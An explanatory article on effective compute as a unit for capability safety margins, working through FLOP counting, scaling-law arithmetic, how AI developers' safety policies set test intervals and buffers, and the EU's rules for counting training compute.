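# Effective compute as a unit for capability safety margins

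## What effective compute measures and what a safety margin is

Effective compute measures an AI model's performance by the amount of training compute that a fixed set of training methods, called the reference recipe, would need to match it. AI developers have used this unit in safety policies to state how far a model is from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards.

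Suppose a developer announces that its newest model is "6x below" the level at which it could help an amateur build a biological weapon. This means that training a model at that level with the reference recipe would take six times as much computation as using the same recipe to match the newest model. It does not mean that the model has a sixth of the dangerous ability, or that a user with six times the money or patience could build the weapon.

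### Counting the arithmetic

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it handles text in fragments of words, the tokens. The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the two approximations that nearly everyone now uses. When a model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, the calculation of how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost of the forward pass. The total for training is therefore about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

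Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The word "active" matters only for models that route each token through a subset of their parameters, since all parameters in a dense model are active.

In the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) applies the first formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The annex also allows an estimate from hardware use (number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × average utilisation) and accepts an error of 30 per cent for either method. If the same model then writes an answer of 10,000 tokens, it uses 2 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 10⁴, or 7.6 × 10¹³ FLOP, which is about a billionth of its training compute, though this ratio doesn't measure how much ability the extra compute adds.

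Both formulas leave out the compute that grows with the length of the text in front of the model (the context length). Kaplan and colleagues justified the omission for models whose width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) is well above one twelfth of the context length. The Commission's footnote replaces the width with the parameter count in this test, so almost any model passes. The omission can cause large errors for long inputs. By the fuller formula of Kaplan and colleagues, a model of width 4,096 with 100,000 tokens in its context uses about three times as much compute per token as the short formula gives.

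### From compute to performance

A scaling law relates compute to performance. The usual measure of performance is loss, the average error in predicting the next token of unseen text, which falls smoothly over wide ranges as compute rises. For compute-efficient training, Kaplan and colleagues fitted loss as proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050. Under this fit, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89. Six times the compute multiplies it by 0.91, so a "6x" gap is a difference of less than 9 per cent in loss. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

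Because the curve's exponent is small, using it to estimate compute from a measured loss magnifies any error in the loss. A 1 per cent error in the loss becomes a 22 per cent error in compute, and a 5 per cent error becomes a factor of 2.7, which is more than half of a 6x margin on a logarithmic scale.

The curve also has limits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes. It treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between experimental settings. The slope also depends on the training recipe, which includes how compute is divided between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the Kaplan group's rule for that division in 2022, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

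People usually call better recipes algorithmic progress. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured it by holding performance fixed and comparing how much training compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less. This factor depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30.

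Effective compute accounts for such gains in efficiency. If a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP with methods that need only a third of the reference recipe's compute, the run counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute.

### The margin and its logarithm

The safety margin M is a ratio of two such quantities:

M = C_eff(threshold) / C_eff(model)

The model is at the threshold when M = 1 and past it when M is below 1. Most of the uncertainty in M comes from the numerator, because it is usually a forecast about a model that nobody has trained yet, while the denominator describes an existing model.

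Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a distance:

log₁₀ M = log₁₀ C_eff(threshold) − log₁₀ C_eff(model)

The unit of this distance is the order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. A 6x margin is 0.78 OOM. If the developer's next run uses three times the training compute (0.48 OOM) and a recipe that is 1.5 times as efficient (0.18 OOM), effective compute rises by 0.65 OOM after rounding, which leaves a margin of 0.12 OOM, or 1.3x. If the forecast of the threshold could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the original margin is 0.78 ± 0.48 OOM, or anywhere from 2x to 18x.

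How long a safety margin lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that gives its author's own view, puts current progress in algorithms and data at around 10x a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2x to 50x. At 10x a year, a developer would use up a 6x margin in about nine months even if it added no chips to its training runs. The margin would last five and a half months at 50x a year and a little over two and a half years at 2x. That is a very wide range for a figure that may be needed to schedule safety work.

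One might hope that the choice of reference recipe would cancel out of the ratio. It does cancel if a better recipe saves the same factor at every scale, because the saving then multiplies the top and the bottom alike. If the two recipes have scaling curves of different slope, it does not. For pure power laws with exponents a (reference recipe) and b (current recipe), the same two levels of loss give

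a × log M(reference) = b × log M(current)

With a = 0.050 and b = 0.060, a margin of 6x in the developer's current compute becomes 8.6x in the reference unit, although the model and the threshold are unchanged. These exponents are illustrative, but unequal slopes do occur. The Epoch AI post describes small experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

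### Why state a margin in compute

The first advantage of measuring a safety margin in compute is that a developer knows the size of a training run before it starts. Regulators like compute for the same reason. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, lists among its merits that it can be quantified objectively, estimated before training and verified afterwards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses this predictability in an illustrative policy, the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*. Under the policy, a developer fits scaling laws to forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed the policy's thresholds. A margin measured in test scores doesn't allow this kind of planning unless someone first relates the scores to an input that the developer controls.

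Compute is also continuous, so it can represent both a 10 per cent increase and a 40-fold increase. A test score can stay at zero for several generations of models and then stop rising once it reaches the maximum.

The third reason, which led policies to include numerical margins, is that a model can pass a threshold between two tests. Tests for dangerous abilities take time and may need their own fine-tuning, so developers run them at intervals. The first Responsible Scaling Policy of the AI developer Anthropic (2023) therefore called for a test at every 4x increase in effective compute and aimed to set warning tests 6x below the level of concern. In the worst case, a model narrowly fails to trigger the warning and is next tested after a 4x increase, when it is still 6/4, or 1.5x, below the threshold. A calendar interval alone cannot guarantee this margin, because a run's effective compute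 may grow by any factor in three months.

The guarantee holds only as far as ability follows compute, which is its weak point. The law-journal article accepts that compute tracks loss smoothly but tracks real-world abilities much less so. For example, in the models that led up to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, arithmetic performance was close to zero in the smaller models and jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. The article replies that all-or-nothing performance is often what counts in practice. The dispute makes little difference to stating a margin, because a score near zero gives almost no information about where the jump will come. The article recommends compute thresholds as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and a margin in compute seems to deserve about the same weight.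 Effective compute does correct one defect of the raw count by accounting for better algorithms, which lower the compute a given ability needs.

### Where the term came from

The term "effective compute" goes back at least to a May 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured efficiency by comparing models at equal performance. For 2012 to 2018, they multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest. In their definition, researchers scale up the models of 2012 until these reach the abilities of 2018, using more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They first considered asking what an elite team of 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but dropped the idea because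 nobody could observe it.

Hernandez and Brown also noted a limit of the unit. Enlarging an earlier game-playing system until it matched AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute or more. If the comparison starts from a still older system, the factor becomes astronomical and may mean little. They advised looking at the whole curve of performance against compute in such cases. A safety margin has the same problem if its reference recipe is too old, because both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio then rest on extrapolation.

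Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, used the term for forecasting in a draft he presented in March 2023 (GovAI, *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, 2023). He defined effective compute as software quality times physical compute, and physical compute as dollars spent times FLOP per dollar. The growth rate of effective compute is therefore the sum of the growth rates of software quality, spending and FLOP per dollar. He then estimated how much more effective compute it would take to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can perform a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. His best guess was 4 OOM, with 1 to 8 plausible. This gap has the same form as a safety margin, and its wide range suggests how hard it is to estimate the effective compute needed for an ability that does not yet exist.

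Anthropic's policy followed in September 2023. It defined effective compute as roughly the compute that training a model would have taken without improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. The company said it would apply this definition by tracking how capabilities scale, for instance through loss on a test set. Counting compute according to the definition and estimating it from measured capabilities can give different numbers.

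### Three conventions and an order of work

There are three main ways to put training, algorithms, inference and money on one scale. Training-equivalent FLOP converts every input into training compute under the reference recipe. Cost-equivalent dollars measure the gap as the money a named actor must spend to close it. Capability-score matching converts a measured score into effective compute using a curve of score against compute.

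Anyone stating or checking a margin does best to start with the definition in the policy in force, because it may already settle what counts. The next step is to count the training compute, with credit for better algorithms, and then to convert inference into the same unit, which requires the training count for comparison. The gap can be priced only after that, because the price depends on how much compute must be bought. Matching scores to compute comes next and gives a figure that does not depend on the developer's own records. The margin is then a short calculation, and the last step is to report it with the convention, the reference recipe and the uncertainty behind it.

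## How safety policies have defined and used the unit

The meaning of a "6x" margin depends on which policy the developer was using and which version was in force when the developer stated it. Since 2023, developers have changed how they define effective compute, how often they test and how much room they leave below a threshold. Anthropic's policy shows most of these changes, because the company kept the term through several rewrites while changing what the term measured.

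### The 2023 definition

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy defines effective compute by assuming no improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning, so better techniques at either stage add to effective compute. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and fine-tuning is the shorter training that adapts it to a particular use.

The company suggested measuring loss on a test set, which does not quite match this wording. Fine-tuning a model to operate a code editor can make it far more useful to an attacker without lowering its average error in predicting text. A developer that tracks only the loss would miss this gain, even though it counts under the wording.

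The wording also doesn't specify the date of the reference recipe. "No improvements" could mean none since the last model the company tested, or none since some fixed year. The choice matters little for a single step, but it can change the total over several steps because the amount of compute a new method saves may depend on the scale of training.

Version 1.0 treated elicitation separately and measured it as a share of training cost. A model belonged to ASL-3, the AI Safety Level that required stronger safeguards, if it showed a dangerous capability immediately or after post-training that cost less than 1 per cent of the total training cost. Post-training included fine-tuning, prompting, tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in many steps). If "cost" means compute, the limit for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is 10²³ FLOP. If it means money, the limit for a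 $100 million run is $1 million, which may also have to pay for staff and data.

The 1 per cent limits what a tester spends but is a poor guide to how much that spending improves the model. Suppose a bare model would reach the threshold at 60 units of effective compute, and the best post-training within the budget helps as much as tripling the training compute. A model with that post-training would reach the threshold at 20 units. A model at 10 units therefore has a margin of 2x under the ASL-3 definition, although a test of the bare model would have suggested 6x. Anthropic also expected that the same budget would almost certainly be enough to remove a model's trained refusals, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests could not keep it below ASL-3.

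### Why the buffer exceeded the interval

The company made its 6x buffer larger than its 4x interval so that training could continue while the tests ran. The worst-case margin of 1.5x therefore shrinks during a round of tests, and by the end it is

Worst-case margin = B / (I × g)

where B is the buffer, I is the interval between tests and g is the growth in effective compute while the testers work. With B = 6 and I = 4, the margin stays above 1 as long as g is below 1.5. A buffer of 4x would have been enough only if testing took no time.

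Compute can quickly grow by a factor of 1.5 within a single training run. If the developer uses the same chips throughout, compute rises in proportion to the days elapsed, so testers have 20 days before it grows by that factor if they start on day 40, but only five if they start on day 10. This is a rough guide, since Anthropic warned that performance may not rise linearly with compute in the middle of a run.

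If a model is equally likely to pass the warning level at any point between two tests, measured on a logarithmic scale, the typical overshoot is 2x. This is less than the worst case and leaves a 3x margin when the warning comes.

The 6x figure was also an upper limit on the buffer. If a warning test triggered before the next level's safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious, meaning its buffer was more than 6x. If so, and if the model was not close to the next level of risk, the company could write new tests and update the policy before resuming training. For higher safety levels, it considered testing at every 2x increase in effective compute. With the same 6x buffer, that would leave a 3x margin in the worst case, not counting any growth during testing.

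The arithmetic is sound, but the buffer works only if the developer can set a test to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, a level no model has reached. To do so, the developer must know how the test score rises with compute and where on that curve the danger begins. Anthropic later dropped the fixed buffer for roughly this reason.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 4x step

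In June 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 64 per cent of the problems on an internal coding test, against 38 per cent for Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best model. Anthropic nevertheless said that the new model fell short of the 4x increase in effective compute that would have required the full set of tests. It does not appear to have published the actual multiple.

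The two statements can both be true. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, a 4x increase in compute lowers the loss by less than 7 per cent, and a small change in loss can accompany a large change in the score on a particular test. If the log-odds of success on the coding test rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, a rise from 38 to 64 per cent with less than 4x the compute implies that 10x would raise the score from 38 to more than 78 per cent, which is steep but not absurd. Much of the gain may also have come from fine-tuning for code, which would hardly affect the loss.

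One criticism is that 4x was too coarse, because a model could go from failing most of a set of coding problems to solving most of them within one step, a large gain in a relevant ability, without getting the full tests. The reply is that the buffer existed to cover such gains. A warning test placed 6x below the threshold still leaves room after a step of up to 4x, however much scores on another test improve. A coding score is also weak evidence about biological weapons. Anthropic did some safety testing anyway and kept the model at the lower level of safeguards.

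The reply works only if the dangerous ability tracks the measure used to set the interval. If the coding gain came from training that the measure did not capture, a 2x interval would also have missed it, and a 6x buffer in the same unit would have given less protection than its size suggests. The criticism therefore seems right to fault the trigger but wrong to focus on the size of the limit. The tasks on which a developer measures the multiple matter more here than whether the limit is 4x or 2x.

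### The 2025 definition

Anthropic later changed the measure. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a K-fold increase in effective compute means that a pretrained model outperforms a baseline model on relevant tasks by as much as the baseline would have improved with K times the training compute. The company planned to track this on a weighted combination of datasets in areas such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and reserved the right to replace the metric.

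This definition starts from performance, where the 2023 wording started from the techniques that went into the model. It also makes the result depend on the choice of tasks and their weights. Suppose that a new model has improved by the equivalent of 8x in coding and 2x in science, and that the developer averages the two on a logarithmic scale:

| Weight on coding | Weight on science | Combined increase | Reaches 4x? |
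|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 2.8x | No |
| 50% | 50% | 4.0x | Yes |
| 75% | 25% | 5.7x | Yes |

The numbers are illustrative. A developer could get different values by combining the scores before converting them to compute. Either way, an outsider who does not know the weights cannot check a claim that a model is under 4x.

Version 2.2 also used the 4x threshold for a different purpose, to determine whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. A model below that standard needed no further testing, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could order an assessment anyway. Once a model reached the standard, Anthropic aimed to finish the assessment and make its decision within about a month.

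This interval no longer came with a fixed buffer, because the company had removed both the 6x buffer and the 1 per cent rule in version 2.0, in October 2024. According to the change log, it did so because specific methods can go out of date and the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer needed. Version 2.0 instead required the company to make a case that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible post-training methods. "Widely accessible" meant within reach of a moderately resourced group that had no confidential information and did not build large amounts of its own infrastructure. The assessment also included informal forecasts of how far test results would rise with more training and better elicitation before the next round.

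Without a fixed buffer, the 4x step can be too large. A model with a 2x margin would be at twice the threshold after one step. Anthropic dealt with this in a footnote that let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than 4x when a model was barely below a threshold.

If the company could not make its case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. It noted that it might do this for a long period when models were not demonstrably close to the threshold. A margin above 1x was therefore no longer enough for a favourable verdict, which also required evidence strong enough to rule out the danger.

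Version 2.2 also used effective compute in a rule that could stop a training run. If a model needed the ASL-3 security standard and the company had not yet implemented it, the company would not train another model of "comparable or greater capabilities", which it defined as 1x or more in effective compute. The rule compared two models directly, so it required no forecast of a threshold, but it had no margin for measurement error. If the measurement could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a model measured at 0.6x might actually be at 1.2x.

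### Elicitation on the calendar

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy excluded elicitation from effective compute. Improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding triggered testing separately, once six months' worth had accumulated, because Anthropic had no metric to estimate their effect more precisely. The first version of the policy had required testing every three months as well as at every 4x increase in effective compute. Anthropic lengthened the interval in October 2024 after finding that it pushed teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones.

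A calendar interval still implies a multiple, which depends on how fast elicitation improves. In an appendix to version 2.2 the company put post-training enhancements at 3x a year in effective compute and called the figure an informal estimate. At that rate three months are worth 1.3x and six months 1.7x. Since either trigger alone leads to a test, the most that can build up between tests is just under 4x from pretraining multiplied by the gain from elicitation:

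- with a three-month limit, 4 × 1.3, or about 5.3x
- with a six-month limit, 4 × 1.7, or about 6.9x

The old 6x buffer would have narrowly covered 5.3x, but not 6.9x. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2023 policy, whose definition already counted fine-tuning gains within the 4x, but it shows that a longer calendar interval reduces the margin just as a larger compute interval does. If elicitation improved at 10x a year, six months of improvement would contribute a factor of 3.2x, and the total could approach 13x.

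The meaning of a margin from this period therefore depends on whether it includes elicitation. "Under 4x" in version 2.2 refers to the pretrained model, while an attacker would use the model with the best tools and prompts available. Anthropic did allow for such an attacker in the comprehensive assessment by testing models without their safety training and considering the fine-tuning and scaffolding a realistic attacker could obtain.

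### Effective compute as a measure of pace

Version 2.2 also used effective compute to define a dangerous capability. Its threshold AI R&D-5 is the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling. The company would consider it reached if the effective training compute of the world's most capable model grew, or looked set to grow, by as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average from three factors:

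4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (algorithmic efficiency) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35x a year

Two years of such growth compressed into one year is 35², or 1,225x, which the company rounded to "~1000x", a difference of less than 0.1 OOM. A bigger problem is that the 35x figure includes post-training, while the definition behind the 4x trigger excludes it. Without post-training's factor of 3, average growth is 11.8x a year, or 138x over two years. A developer that measured only pretrained models would not reach 1,000x until it made 2.8 years of progress at the past rate in a single year. The threshold would therefore be triggered much later than the policy intended.

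Squaring also doubles any error on the logarithmic scale. If post-training had contributed 2x a year, the threshold would be about 550x, and at 5x a year it would be about 3,500x. The threshold's original description (two years of progress in one) is easier to defend than the number.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, sets a threshold for automated research and development that a model can meet in either of two ways. One is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires double the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities. In a footnote's example, a normal year brings 3x more compute and algorithms that are 3x as efficient, for an "effective scaleup" of 9x. Double the rate then means 81x in a year (9 × 9), not 18x, which would be only about 1.3 years of normal progress.

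The test is demanding. In the example, if compute keeps growing at 3x a year, algorithms must supply the remaining 27x. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms would have to progress at three times their normal speed for the overall pace to double. The footnote distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the input may not double the progress.

The test has two further conditions. Anthropic compares the observed or expected pace with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automating research, rather than adding staff or chips, caused a substantial part of the doubling. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing pace would not meet the test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The company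 wants to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, but conceded that this had proved difficult to put into practice.

A model also meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of 5. If the staff cost $100 million a year, the limit would be $500 million, and a system that did the same work for $600 million would not qualify. A fall in the price of computation could bring that system within the limit without any further training, so a safety margin measured in training compute would not reflect the change.

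Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy no longer has a compute trigger for testing. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, but it does not quantify that phrase. For a model used only internally, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The 4x interval and the 6x buffer appear only in the policy's change log. A "6x" margin stated today may still be useful, but the current policy does not define it or establish that it is adequate.

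### Intervals at other developers

OpenAI chose a shorter interval than Anthropic. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) committed to running evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute rose by more than 2x or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. The main text does not define effective compute. The separate mention of breakthroughs is puzzling if the unit already counts better algorithms, though it may have been a precaution against gains that nobody had yet measured. OpenAI set no numerical buffer, but it did use a compute multiplier as a sign of danger. Its example of fully autonomous AI research, at the highest risk level, was a model that finds and validates a 2x improvement in compute efficiency by itself.

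Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a longer interval, with tests at every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned for a safety buffer but did not give its size. With a 6x buffer like Anthropic's, a model could have used up the whole buffer between two tests.

The intervals differ less when converted into time. Anthropic estimated that growth in compute and algorithms averaged 11.8x a year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, effective compute doubles in 3.4 months, quadruples in 6.8 and grows sixfold in 8.7, so a three-month calendar rule would nearly always lead to a test before any of the three compute intervals did. The compute rule mattered mainly for sudden jumps, such as a much larger training run.

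| Policy | Compute interval | Other timing | Numerical buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (September 2023) | 4x | Every 3 months | 6x |
| OpenAI, beta (December 2023) | 2x | As often as needed | None |
| Google DeepMind, first version (May 2024) | 6x | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | None |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 | None | Before covered deployments | None |
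| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | 4x | Every 6 months of elicitation progress | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | None | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | None |

The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, has no compute interval, and its change log does not mention the removal. OpenAI now tests any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold for which it has not already reported adequate safeguards. That includes models released to the public, agents that substantially extend what AI can do (even if only the company uses them) and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains. One possible reason for the change is OpenAI's observation in the framework that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Tests run at intervals of training compute would be slow to detect such gains.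 The company also treats the result of any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do.

OpenAI measures the pace of AI self-improvement in calendar time. One sign of its Critical level is an improvement as large as the step from its model o1 to its model o3 in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, for example four weeks. This pace must be sustained for several months. If normal progress is 9x a year, as in Anthropic's example, three months at five times the normal pace would bring roughly 16x, compared with 1.7x at the normal pace. OpenAI's test requires a much sharper acceleration than Anthropic's doubling, but over a shorter period.

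OpenAI was still using its Preparedness Framework in 2026. In May, when it published a separate governance framework, the company called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) bases this conclusion on expert assessments and on internal evaluations from the preceding few days, which had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity.

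According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025, and all but those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA covered the frequency of evaluations. The policies usually provided for testing during training and both before and after deployment. xAI and the coding company Magic relied more heavily on benchmark scores than most of the others. Outsiders can reproduce a benchmark score more easily than a multiple of effective compute, but a developer can't use the score to work out how much larger the next training run can safely be.

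## Counting training compute and crediting better algorithms

Effective compute can be calculated from a developer's records by multiplying the training FLOP by the compute multiplier, the factor by which the developer's methods cut the training compute needed for a given performance. The FLOP count can differ tenfold depending on what it includes. The multiplier can differ as much depending on the reference recipe and the size of the run used to measure it, so either difference can exceed a 6x margin.

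### What a training total may include

The usual estimate of pretraining compute, 6 FLOP per parameter per token, needs care only with sparse models, where only the parameters active for each token count. Suppose such a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its pretraining compute is then 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 600 billion parameters would overstate this fifteenfold, at 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

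Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Writing an attempt takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and training on it takes another 6. If the developer trains on one attempt in ten and all attempts are of similar length, each token trained on takes 10 × 2 + 6, or 26 FLOP per parameter. Counting only the parameter updates would miss 77 per cent of this compute.

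A compute total that counts only pretraining can miss most of what changed between two models. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report by the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from post-training and reinforcement learning alone. If that is right, a pretraining count would have shown no progress over that period.

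Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The Epoch AI post on algorithmic progress gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities while using 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Distillation saves compute for anyone who already has the teacher, but it doesn't help a frontier developer in the same way, because someone must first train a model with the abilities the student will copy.

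Staff learn something from the training runs that a developer abandons, but someone who copied the final recipe would not need to repeat those runs.

### The European Commission's rules

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so what counts as training compute has legal consequences. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a narrow count and a cumulative one. The narrow count covers only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and applies to models without systemic risk. Providers must use the cumulative count to determine whether a model has crossed 10²⁵ FLOP. As a general rule, this count covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

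| Compute spent on | In the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer merged into the model or started it from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
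| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. The annex does not mention the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, but the general rule and the treatment of rejected samples suggest that these count too. An operation counts the same at any numerical precision, so a developer can't lower its total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

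The least intuitive rule is that the teacher's training compute counts if the developer starts the student from the teacher's weights, but not if the student learns from the teacher's outputs. The Commission says it leaves out public synthetic data because nobody may be able to tell it from other public data, but it gives no reason for leaving out the teacher. A practical reason may be that the student's developer often doesn't know how much compute another company used to train the teacher.

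According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify someone else's model take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, they can use up to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP without taking on those duties. That is over thirty times the post-training budget in Anthropic's first policy, if we read that policy's 1 per cent of training cost as compute.

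The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, though they do not bind the courts. The Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August 2026. It has said that the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves, so anyone who bases a margin on these rules should give the date of the version used.

### One model with a tenfold range of totals

An invented example shows how much the rules matter. A developer trained a student model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The teacher model had 200 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. The teacher generated 2 trillion tokens of private text for the student, and the developer kept a quarter of them. The developer also abandoned several early versions of the student.

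| Item | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Student's parameter updates | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Text written by the teacher | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Abandoned student runs | 0.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Teacher's own training | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 12.0 × 10²⁴ |

The Commission's cumulative count gives 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. If the teacher's text had been public, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁴. If the developer had started the student from the teacher's weights, it would be 11.6 × 10²⁴, and the presumption of systemic risk would apply. The Commission accepts a 30 per cent error in an estimate, which is about 0.11 OOM, while the smallest and largest totals in the table differ by about one OOM.

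A margin can use any of these totals, as long as the multiplier is calculated from the same one. Suppose the student performs as well as a reference-recipe model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its multiplier is then 7.5 on the narrowest count and 0.75 on the widest, and both give an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mixing the two counts gives a wrong result, even though each number is correct for its own count. Multiplying the narrowest total by the widest count's multiplier gives 9 × 10²³ FLOP, while the reverse gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a hundred times larger.

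According to the Epoch AI post, researchers typically count only the small model's compute, so the teacher's contribution appears in their published estimates as a large gain in efficiency. A developer that has already counted the teacher's compute can easily count the teacher's contribution twice by applying one of these estimates.

A developer that relies on the narrow count can also misjudge its next run. If it trains the student with ten times the compute but keeps the same teacher, the student may improve much less than a scaling law for ordinary training predicts. Forecasting distilled models therefore requires a separate scaling curve.

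### Deriving the multiplier

The multiplier compares two loss curves. Each shows how far the loss lies above its floor. With C FLOP, the reference recipe reaches A·C^(−a) and the new recipe reaches A′·C^(−a′). The effective compute of a new-recipe run is the size of the reference run, C_ref, that reaches the same loss:

A · C_ref^(−a) = A′ · C^(−a′)

Solving for C_ref and dividing by C gives the multiplier:

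m(C) = C_ref / C = (A/A′)^(1/a) · C^(a′/a − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the new recipe's curve is steeper, the multiplier grows with the size of the run. For example, with a′/a = 1.2, a run 1,000 times as large has a multiplier about 4 times as large (1,000^0.2 ≈ 4).

This matters because developers usually measure a new method in small runs. Suppose a developer finds a multiplier of 3 at 10²² FLOP and then trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it assumes the multiplier is constant, it will calculate that the model has 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute and that a threshold at 5.4 × 10²⁶ is 6x away. But if a′/a = 1.2, the multiplier at full size is 3 × 3,000^0.2, or about 15. The model's effective compute is then about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the margin is only 1.2x.

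The uncertainty grows with the distance between the test and the full run:

error in log₁₀ m = error in a′/a × log₁₀(full run / test run)

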